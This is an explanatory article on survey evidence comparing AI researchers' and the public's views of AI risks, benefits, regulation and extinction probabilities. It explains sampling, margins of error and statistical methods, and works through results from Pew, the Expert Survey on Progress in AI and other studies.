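# How AI researchers and the public differ on AI risk, military use and pauses: the survey evidence

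## Who is asked, and how a gap is measured

Some teams survey the researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) about its risks, while pollsters survey ordinary adults. Commentators often compare the two groups' answers on three subjects: whether AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, whether armed forces should use it (above all in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack), and whether its development should slow down or pause. They usually conclude that researchers and the public disagree.

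AI researchers and the public often differ on AI risk, military use and pauses. The gap is the difference between the two groups' answers, which pollsters express in percentage points or, where people marked a rating scale, in points on that scale. Its size is harder to determine because it depends on whom the survey team reached, how it asked the question, and which of several possible numbers it published.

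The meaning of a gap depends on the subject. If researchers and the public give different probabilities of a catastrophe, at least one group has misjudged the danger. Whether a scientist should help build weapons is largely a question of values, and expertise in AI doesn't make a researcher's answer decisive. People also dispute how much weight researchers' forecasts deserve. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that familiarity with the technology puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, but add that experts in AI research may lack forecasting skill. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They think asking for probabilities reveals very little about how varied and unsure researchers are.

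### Finding the researchers

Survey teams compile their own lists of AI researchers from publications because no register exists. In practice, an AI researcher is therefore someone who has published a paper on AI or machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. For the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to everyone with findable contact details who had published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR, around 20,000 people in all. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group. They took 43,325 articles from the AI sections of the preprint server arXiv, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random 99,516 of them. This group included scientists from other fields who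 apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About one in twenty respondents said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all.

Some pollsters use a still broader category, AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, uses the term for people whose work or research relates to AI. Pew collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 conferences, kept those who lived in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The conferences included NeurIPS, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and several trade expos, so an AI expert in this sense may never have trained a model.

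In each of these surveys, fewer than one in five people invited responded. A response rate this low leaves room for nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who respond hold different views from those who don't.

### Reaching the public

For the public, a nearly complete list does exist. Pew Research Center recruits its American Trends Panel by mailing invitations to random households from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes part, and those who join answer surveys regularly. The panel is a probability sample because invitations go out at random and nearly every adult could have received one.

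In an opt-in panel, people volunteer and the pollster picks respondents from among them. YouGov, whose polls for news organisations supply many of the figures on AI, uses this kind of panel.

Both sorts of pollster then weight the answers. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, each young man's answer counts for more. Weights for an opt-in panel must also correct for any differences between people who sign up for surveys and people who never would, which census tables don't record. Researcher samples can't be weighted this way without an agreed description of the whole population of researchers. Pew left its expert answers unweighted for this reason.

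### Three kinds of comparison

The cleanest comparison uses matched questions, which one team asks both groups in the same or nearly the same words. McClain and colleagues did this with US adults and US-based experts, so neither wording nor country can explain a gap between the answers. The two groups answered at about the same time, the public within one week of August 2024 and the experts between mid-August and the end of October.

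Other teams have used the same design on a smaller scale or a narrower subject. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated the same statements about AI in ten years' time. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how AI experts and registered US voters judged the likelihood and impact of the same 18 scenarios. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed researchers and the public on whether AI systems could have experiences of their own. These studies can measure the gap between the experts and members of the public who answered, but not whether it extends to those who didn't.

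A cheaper method is to survey only researchers, using questions from an earlier public poll, and compare their answers with the poll's published results. O'Donovan and colleagues took questions from 2023 polls of the UK public and put them to researchers a year later. Their respondents worked in 92 countries, and only 11 percent of those who named a country named the UK. The team found no substantial difference between UK-based researchers and the others on the major issues, but still warned against reading the comparisons too precisely.

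Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made a closer comparison, between researchers' answers from 2019 and a 2018 poll of US adults. But the trust questions still differed. The public said how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop or manage AI, while the researchers said how much they would trust each organisation if it could strongly shape advanced AI. Between the two surveys, OpenAI announced that it would stop being a pure non-profit, so the researchers were judging an organisation that had changed since the public rated it. Borrowed questions can detect a big difference in outlook, but a gap of five points could easily come from the difference in year or country.

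Comparing two unrelated surveys gives the weakest evidence of a gap. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard University with the researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey, using a question adapted from that survey. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was about 50 percent, against 5 percent among researchers. The paper lists likely reasons for the difference: the audience was self-selected, the populations differed, the event's organisers added a qualification to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. There is no way to tell how much of the 45-point difference each reason explains. The audience was not a national sample, but comparing a national poll with an unrelated researcher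 survey raises most of the same problems. Such comparisons can do little more than suggest a gap worth testing with matched questions.

### Shares, ratings and probabilities

Even with perfect samples and identical wording, a comparison fails if the two numbers are in different units. Survey reports on AI mostly use three: the share of people who are worried, the mean on a rating scale, and the median probability that people assign to an event. (The mean is the ordinary average. The median is the middle answer once all of them stand in order.)

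In a hypothetical survey, a pollster asks ten people whether AI worries them, how concerned they are on a scale from 0 to 3, and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

| People | Worried? | Concern (0 = not at all, 1 = a little, 2 = somewhat, 3 = very) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | No | 0 | 0% each |
| Three | Yes | 1 | 1% each |
| One | Yes | 1 | 2% |
| One | Yes | 1 | 5% |
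| One | Yes | 3 | 90% |

Sixty percent of the group is worried, but the mean rating is 0.8, which is less than "a little". The median probability is 1 percent, while the mean is 10 percent, nearly all of it due to one person. The group sounds alarmed if a report gives only the 60 percent, and calm if it gives only the 1 percent. If the report labeled the first figure "public" and the second "researchers", it would appear to show a large gap between two groups, even though both figures describe the same people.

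The measures also change for different reasons. If the most pessimistic person lowered their estimate from 90 percent to 10, the mean probability would fall from 10 percent to 2, but the median and the share of worried people would not change. If the pollster counted only those who are "very" concerned, the share would drop from 60 percent to 10 without anybody changing their mind.

Real answers are skewed in the same way. A 2023 survey asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 who answered.

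The mean on a rating scale can also hide how opinions are distributed. Zhang and colleagues measured support for military research from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). A mean of 0 on that scale could come from respondents who all have no opinion, or from an even split between strong supporters and strong opponents. Pollsters who report percentages can list "don't know" answers separately, but a mean can't show them. Zhang and colleagues assigned the respondents who gave those answers the overall average of everyone else.

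### The margin of error on a gap

Even when the units match, some of a measured gap could be due to chance. McClain and colleagues found that 56 percent of 1,013 experts and 17 percent of 5,410 US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, a gap of 39 percentage points.

If both groups were simple random samples, the 95 percent margin of sampling error for the difference would be

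$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1013} + \frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{5410}} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3 points either way. Each fraction under the root measures how much chance scatters one group's percentage, and the 1.96 widens the result until it would capture the true difference in 95 of 100 repetitions. So luck in the draw might turn a true gap of 36 or 42 into a measured 39. It could hardly create the gap from nothing.

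Adding the two groups' separate margins together is a common mistake. Pew Research Center gives 3.1 points for the experts and 1.6 for the public, which would make 4.7. But the errors in two independent samples often partly cancel, and the right way to combine them is to square each, add the squares and take the root, which gives 3.5. (That is slightly above 3.2 mainly because published margins are normally worked out for an answer of 50 percent, where chance has the most play.)

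The simple formula ignores weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the results are less precise, as if fewer people had been surveyed. For 5,410 people the formula gives a margin of at most 1.3 points, but Pew published 1.6, which is what a simple random sample of about 3,750 would produce. The effect is larger in an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for that poll, while the formula gives 2.1, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. The correction barely matters in the Pew comparison, because the smaller expert sample contributes most of the uncertainty.

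The selection of the experts matters far more, and no margin of sampling error covers it. The experts' margin of 3.1 points is exactly what the simple formula gives for 1,013 people. The formula treats them as a random sample of all AI experts, but they are the people on one list who chose to reply. If 46 percent of the other 6,920 people on the list would have given the positive answer, the figure for the whole list would be 47 percent and the gap 30 points, well outside the range implied by the margin. A different set of conferences might also change the gap, in either direction. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, the Pew researcher Brian Kennedy said that the results represent the experts who responded, not all AI experts.

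### The main surveys, 2016 to 2026

- 2016: first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, authors at NeurIPS and ICML.
- 2018: the poll of 2,000 US adults that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.
- 16 September to 13 October 2019: Zhang and colleagues, 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors.
- November 2021 to June 2026: Pew Research Center (2026), six polls of US adults with a repeated question on AI in daily life, the latest on 22–28 June 2026.
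- 12 June to 3 August 2022: second Expert Survey, 738 authors at NeurIPS and ICML.
- 5–24 October 2023: third Expert Survey, 2,778 authors from six venues. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024.
- 20 June to 22 July 2024: O'Donovan and colleagues, 4,260 authors of arXiv papers.
- 12 August to 31 October 2024: McClain and colleagues, 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts.
- 17–23 February 2026: Pew Research Center (2026), 5,119 US adults.
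- 17 February to 20 March and 16 June to 19 July 2026: Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,330 and then 1,320 US adults.
- 16–19 March 2026: CBS News with YouGov, 2,500 US adults.
- 20 April to 11 May 2026: Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters.
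- September 2026: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, US adults.
- 24–28 September 2026: AP-NORC, 2,140 US adults, in the poll that Labow reports.

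## Surveys that compare both groups on risks and benefits

In five survey comparisons from the United States and Europe, the public was more pessimistic about AI in general than the people who study or build it. It is harder to establish exactly what the public is pessimistic about. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an "optimism gap", in which the two groups worry about much the same harms but the public doubts that AI will bring much good. If they are right, researchers take the public's fears seriously but weigh them against benefits that many people don't expect. Much of the evidence fits this explanation, but the findings on job loss, loneliness and loss of control over AI don't.

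### Overall verdicts

In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed experts and US adults about their overall views of AI and their specific concerns. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each answer. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned, and a minus sign means the answer was more common among the public.

| Answer | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 | 39 |
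| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 | 36 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 | −36 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 | 52 |
| AI will harm me personally | 15 | 43 | −28 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| Fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 | −25 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 | −31 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 | −20 |
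| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Want more control over AI in my life | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56 | about 60 | about −4 |

Asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, 47 percent of experts were more excited than concerned, and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned and 11 percent more excited. In each group 38 percent leaned neither way, so experts were no more likely than the public to take a side.

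For their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues reused a question on the balance of risks and benefits from a 2023 poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Nine percent of the AI researchers surveyed thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the UK public. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers and 57 percent of the public thought either that the benefits are greater or that the two are balanced.

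This comparison is limited because it sets a global sample of researchers against a British public. The team's check on its UK-based researchers solves only half the problem, since it can't show how the public elsewhere would have answered. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite an eight-country survey from 2021 in which people in developing countries were more enthusiastic about AI than people in developed ones. About 17 percent of O'Donovan's researchers worked in low- and middle-income countries, so a public sample from the same places might have been less negative than the British one. The year between the surveys may have had the opposite effect, though nobody has measured either one. Pew found that concern in the United States had grown since 2021, and if UK opinion moved the same way, a public poll from mid-2024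 would have shown a wider gap.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller, more recent survey, which put the same questions to 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public in 2025. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people trade survey answers. Forty-six percent of practitioners and 83 percent of the public judged AI's present effect on society negative. Fifty-one percent of practitioners and 77 percent of the public said the same of its future effect.

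This 37-point gap is close to Pew's 39, but one shouldn't be taken as confirming the other. Both of Loakman and Lin's groups were far more negative than the corresponding groups in O'Donovan's comparison. Their practitioners differ as much from O'Donovan's researchers (46 percent negative against 9) as from their own public sample. The questions were different, and people who answer a link on Reddit may have stronger feelings about AI than most. The gap runs in the same direction in every study, but its size varies a lot with the sample and the question.

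### Benefits and harms, asked separately

A survey question about whether AI will be good or bad for the country overall can't test the "optimism gap" interpretation, because a person who answers "bad" may expect great harm or only very little benefit.

Some questions mention both benefit and harm but don't measure them separately. Pew asked people whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and they couldn't choose both. A third of the public said they were unsure. The gap between experts and the public was 52 points on benefit and 28 on harm, but those figures differ only because some people chose neither answer. Among people who did choose, 84 percent of experts and 36 percent of the public expected to benefit, so the gap was 48 points on both benefit and harm. The result therefore doesn't support the view that the two groups disagree more about benefit than about harm.

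O'Donovan and colleagues asked about benefits and risks separately. Their questionnaire, again following the Office for National Statistics, listed ways in which AI "could have a positive impact on people's lives" and ways in which it could have a negative one, and respondents ticked all that applied. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers chose the statement that AI couldn't have a positive impact, compared with 36 percent of the UK public. Disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three negative impacts for both groups. Fourth was worse customer service for the public and reduced social interaction for researchers.

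Two groups can rank harms in the same order even when one is far more worried about all of them, so a shared ranking is limited evidence that they agree. Ratings avoid this problem because they measure how worried each group is.

Luye Bao's University of Wisconsin-Madison dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a survey of 2,352 US-based scientists who had published on AI. In March and April 2022, the scientists rated how likely AI was to bring about five good and five bad outcomes, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). A nationally representative sample of 2,700 US adults had rated the same ten outcomes in early 2020, in a survey for *Whose AI?* by Bao, Krause and colleagues.

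The scientists' mean across the five benefits was 4.8, and the public's was 3.9. Across the five harms, both means were 4.6. The widest gap was on strengthening the US economy (5.2 for scientists, 3.7 for the public), followed by improving people's health (5.3 and 4.0). On harms, the two groups' means were nearly the same. Both were 4.6 for threats to personal liberties, and for workers losing their jobs to automation the scientists' mean was 5.0 and the public's 5.1.

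These are the best numbers for the "optimism gap", but both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and the public answered two years before the scientists. If the public has since raised its estimate of the harms and scientists haven't, the two groups' estimates are no longer equal.

Brauner and colleagues got a less clear-cut result in Germany. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI driving cars by itself or dividing society, and gave each respondent a random 15. Academic experts, most of them based in Germany, and the German public rated each scenario on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, which the team converted to a range from −100 to 100. They also rated harm to society, but the team dropped that rating because it correlated so closely with personal risk. Mean usefulness was 15 among experts and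 −5 among the public, a larger gap than for mean risk, which was 19 among experts and 35 among the public.

In Germany the gap on risk was about three quarters as large as the gap on benefits, while there was no gap on risk in Bao's American data. One likely reason is that respondents rated different things. Bao's scientists and the US public judged whether particular harms would happen, while the Germans judged how risky every development would be for them, including the pleasant ones. Experts and the public could agree about the listed harms and still disagree about whether a useful application is safe. In the German survey, for example, the public rated AI that "improves our health" at 5 for risk and the experts rated it at −19.

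### People who expect both

Averages can't show whether the same people expect both benefits and harms from AI. In a 2025 article on AI scientists' and lay publics' views, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard examined this using latent profile analysis, a statistical method for sorting respondents into types.

The method assumes that a sample mixes a few hidden types of people, each with its own typical answers. Suppose type *k* makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the sample, and its members' ratings on question *j* scatter in a bell curve $N$ around a mean $\mu_{jk}$ with a spread of $\sigma_j$. The probability density of person *i*'s whole set of ratings is then

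$$f(y_i) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j N(y_{ij};\, \mu_{jk}, \sigma_j)$$

A computer adjusts the shares and means of the types until the survey ratings are as probable as it can make them. Researchers try this with different numbers of types, pick the number that fits well without needless complexity, and then name each type based on its means. They call a type with high ratings on both risks and benefits "ambivalent", whether or not anyone in the survey felt torn.

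O'Donovan and colleagues give the article's results, in percent:

| Type | Risks | Benefits | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Scientists are both more optimistic and more ambivalent than the public because they are about as likely to see high risks but much more likely to see high benefits. The ambivalent and sceptical types together include everyone who sees high risks, which is 50 percent of scientists and 47 percent of the public. Far more scientists see high benefits, at 62 percent compared with 26 percent of the public. About four in five scientists who see high risks also see high benefits, compared with fewer than half of the members of the public who see high risks.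 The rest count as sceptical.

The sizes of the types deserve some caution. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each type, and those probabilities depend on how common the types are. In a simplified case with one benefit rating and one risk rating, suppose ambivalent people centre on 6 and 6, ambiguous people on 4.5 and 4.5, and ratings scatter around these centres with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody answers 5.5 to both. With the scientists' shares of 41 and 29 percent, and leaving the other types aside, the probability that this person is ambivalent is

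$$\frac{0.41\,e^{-0.25}}{0.41\,e^{-0.25} + 0.29\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.75$$

where each exponent is half the squared distance from the type's centre. With the public's shares of 21 and 46 percent, the same answers give 0.49, and the person goes down as ambiguous. If a team fits the model to each group separately, then, identical answers can end up under different labels.

The types also depend on the method used. In the dissertation, Bao sorted the same survey of scientists with latent class analysis, a related technique that works on categories, after collapsing the seven answers into three bands. The ambivalent share of scientists was again 41 percent, but the sceptical share was 21 percent, more than double the later figure. The public was 29 percent ambivalent and 33 percent negative, with no supportive type. Both methods still show a large gap between scientists and the public on benefits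 and little or none on risks. In the dissertation, 62 percent of each group saw high risks, while 64 percent of scientists and 29 percent of the public saw high benefits.

### From ratings to a verdict

People may also agree about the risks and benefits but weigh them differently. Brauner and colleagues tested this by regression, a method that finds the formula which best predicts one rating from others. With overall value *V*, risk *R* and benefit *B* all on a scale from −1 to 1, the formulas were

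$$\text{Experts: } V = -0.101 - 0.195R + 0.623B$$

$$\text{Public: } V = -0.036 - 0.361R + 0.703B$$

In their overall verdicts, experts gave each point of benefit about three times as much weight as each point of risk, while the public gave it about twice as much. The study's conclusion is that experts discount risk more heavily. The three-to-one ratio is imprecise because the survey included only 119 experts. The 95 percent range for their weight on risk runs from about −0.08 to −0.31, but even −0.31 is weaker than the public's −0.36.

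The two groups value AI differently mainly because they rate its risks and benefits differently. How they weigh those ratings explains hardly any of the gap. On a scale from −100 to 100, the public's average value rating was −20 and the experts' was −4. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' formula still gives −20. The experts' formula gives less weight to risk but also starts from a lower baseline, and for the average member of the public these two differences cancel out.

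Differences in perceived benefit contribute more than differences in perceived risk to the gap between the experts' and the public's verdicts. With the experts' weights, perceived benefit contributes 13 points and perceived risk contributes 3. With the public's weights, the contributions are 14 and 6 points. Benefits therefore account for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the combined effect.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that people doubt the benefits first. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI flying aeroplanes may rate it useless, dangerous and bad all at once. That seems to happen more among the public, where the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64, against −0.30 among experts. (At −1, the people who saw the most risk would always see the least benefit.) The stronger link also fits Bao's finding that fewer members of the public see both high risks and high benefits.

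### Control and regulation

The two groups' views are closest on control and regulation of AI. In Pew's surveys, just over half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Sixty-two percent of the public and 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

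Similar shares of both groups also distrusted companies, with 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of experts having little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts differed much more by employer, with 60 percent of those at universities lacking confidence compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. A sample with more experts from industry would therefore have shown a wider gap with the public.

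Researchers and the public can share the worry that regulation will fall short and still disagree on what the rules should be. Pew asked only whether respondents worried more about too much regulation or too little. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, both groups favoured safeguards now, but the public did so more strongly, with a mean of 1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2 against 0.79 among researchers. The public leaned slightly towards agreeing that developers should never build such systems (mean 0.20), while researchers leaned towards disagreeing (−0.70).

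Whether researchers and the public agree about training data depends on how "don't know" answers are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images. In universities 47 percent said yes, and in industry 43 percent. In a 2023 UK poll by the research firm Public First, the public's figure was 37 percent, but 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers. Without those answers, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

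Loakman and Lin found far less agreement. In their survey, 31 percent of practitioners would let companies train on public data without explicit consent, compared with 4 percent of the public. The researchers O'Donovan surveyed could also choose an opt-out system as a compromise, while Loakman and Lin's respondents had to agree or disagree with a single statement. That may explain part of the difference between the surveys, and the small volunteer samples may explain another part.

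### Harms that divide the groups

Experts and the public appear to differ on AI's risks as well as its benefits. In Pew's surveys, the two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information and bias. But the public was more than twice as likely as experts to be highly concerned about job loss, and the share highly concerned about the loss of human connection was 20 points higher among the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarises *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* as finding that US voters considered societal-scale risks both more likely and more impactful than AI experts did.

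Experts' optimism about AI's benefits also has exceptions. Only about one in ten people in either of Pew's groups thought AI would be good for elections, and few expected it to help the news.

The table gives the mean rating of how likely each harm in Brauner's scenarios is within ten years, from −100 ("will not happen") to 100 ("will happen").

| In ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
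| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 |
| creates many jobs | 16 | −31 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts judged each one. With so few experts, a difference of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. The gaps on favouritism, loneliness, control, job creation and the destruction of humanity are all much larger than that.

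Experts expected more favouritism than the public did, and they also rated it riskier (62 against 38, though that difference is borderline). The public expected more loneliness and more loss of control. This helps to explain why the two groups seemed to agree so closely in O'Donovan's comparison. Disinformation, misuse of data and cybercrime are things people do with AI, and experts are at least as worried as the public about harms of that sort. A list with more items about machines replacing people would probably have produced less agreement.

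In Pew's survey, the public was much more likely than the experts to expect fewer jobs overall. In Germany, experts were at least as likely as the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs, but they were more likely to expect it to create many too. If American experts think the same way, part of Pew's gap on employment is a disagreement about the benefit of new jobs. The rest may have more to do with how bad each group thinks the losses would be. The German public rated the destruction of many jobs at −34, while the experts' average rating was 3, slightly better than neutral. The public is not always more pessimistic about work, however. In Pew's survey, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

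That explanation doesn't apply to the scenario in which AI destroys humanity, which has no hidden benefit and which both groups rated as very bad. They disagreed about whether it will happen. The experts came close to ruling it out (−76), while the public's average (−20) was only moderately below the middle of the scale. These ratings aren't probabilities and can't be converted into percentages.

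## Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe

The German ratings suggest that the public fears extinction from AI more than researchers do, as people often claim, but the ratings are not percentages. The best-known percentages come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. That figure is accurate, but the same answers also yield figures two or three times as high. These results can be compared with a public poll only if the poll used the same kind of question.

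### How the Expert Survey asks about extinction

Katja Grace's team described the topic as "the future of AI progress" in its invitations to the 2023 round and didn't mention risk. It paid respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents. The extinction question came in three versions, and each respondent saw only one. All three began "What probability do you put on" and described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named, and one had a time limit.

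Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about AI's overall impact. The team asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last row of the table gives the probabilities for "extremely bad". All the results come from Grace and colleagues.

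| Version | Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact | High-level machine intelligence | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

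AI Impacts explains that the century version of the extinction question got only 655 answers because the other respondents saw a different version, and that at least 95 percent of respondents answered one of the three versions.

Because chance decided who saw which version, any difference between the three comes from the wording or from luck in the draw. The control version produced an odd result. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the control version describes a narrower event and should get lower answers than the open-ended one. Its mean was 3.2 points higher. The answers had standard deviations of 23 points (open-ended) and 26 points (control), so the 95 percent margin on the difference is

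$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321} + \frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 2.3$$

which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had far fewer answers to these questions, but the means came out in the same order, at 15.7 percent for the open-ended version and 20.5 for control. Perhaps people find extinction easier to imagine once somebody names a mechanism. Some may also have read the control version as a conditional question, about how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI.

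The medians overstate the difference. The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent rose only from 47 to 51 percent. In the open-ended version, at least half the respondents answered 5 percent or less and 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, so at most 3 percent gave an answer in between. With so few answers in the middle, a small number of people can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

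(In one sentence of their paper, Grace and colleagues describe these shares as people who gave more than 10 percent. That can't be right for the control version, because no more than half the answers can lie above a median of 10.)

It is also unclear how much of the probability is for extinction alone. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's role in the world, even if people survived. It concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. "A 5 percent chance of extinction" is therefore a misleading summary of the median researcher's answer.

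The 2023 figures are the latest published from this series. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, from October 2025, reports only the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in mid-2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". The median for "extremely bad" was also 5 percent in the earlier rounds, but only 2 percent in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who also sampled authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers might answer differently today, because AI has since become far more autonomous and far better at speeding up AI research, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes.

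### Calm and alarming headlines from the same answers

A journalist could take any of these headlines from the 2023 results, and all of them would be accurate:

- Half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or similar at 5 percent or less.
- AI researchers put the risk at one in six, on average.
- Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance.
- Two in three AI researchers think good outcomes from advanced AI are more likely than bad ones.

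The 5 percent and the one in six come from the same 1,321 people. The less worried half of them gave at most 5 percent each, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2. The more worried half must supply the rest, which takes an average answer of at least

$$\frac{16.2 - 0.5 \times 5}{0.5} = 27.4$$

percent. The range covered by the middle half of the answers leads to a similar conclusion. It was 19 points wide, and its lower end can't be below 0, so the most worried quarter of researchers gave at least 19 percent.

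The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. There is a reason to prefer the mean for pooling the researchers' opinions, on the grounds that any of them might be right, because it reflects how worried the most worried people are. But the mean also gives a lot of weight to people who may have picked a high number without much thought.

On the overall-impact question, 68 percent of researchers gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among researchers who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

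The choice of average also affects whether a reporter would conclude that researchers had become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by about a third, from 14 percent to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent. The share of researchers who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38 percent.

Some surveys of researchers don't ask for a probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Researchers might agree with that statement whether they think the chance is 1 percent or 60 percent.

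### Estimates from the public

The closest public counterpart to the overall-impact question comes from *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 US adults. Zhang and colleagues later compared this survey with researchers' answers on trust. The 2018 survey asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day, and to choose the long-run impact they expected it to have on humanity. Its definition was less demanding than the Expert Survey's, because machines only had to outperform the median human at almost all tasks that matter to today's economy.

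Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", which the questionnaire linked to possible human extinction, and 22 percent chose "on balance bad". Twenty-one percent chose "on balance good" and 5 percent "extremely good". Eighteen percent didn't know.

Zhang and Dafoe present these results alongside the 2016 Expert Survey, in which researchers gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the public survey's 12 percent is a share of respondents and the 9 percent is a probability. Someone who expects a good outcome but sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction would choose "on balance good" in the public survey and not count toward the 12 percent. In the researcher survey, the same belief would have raised the average.

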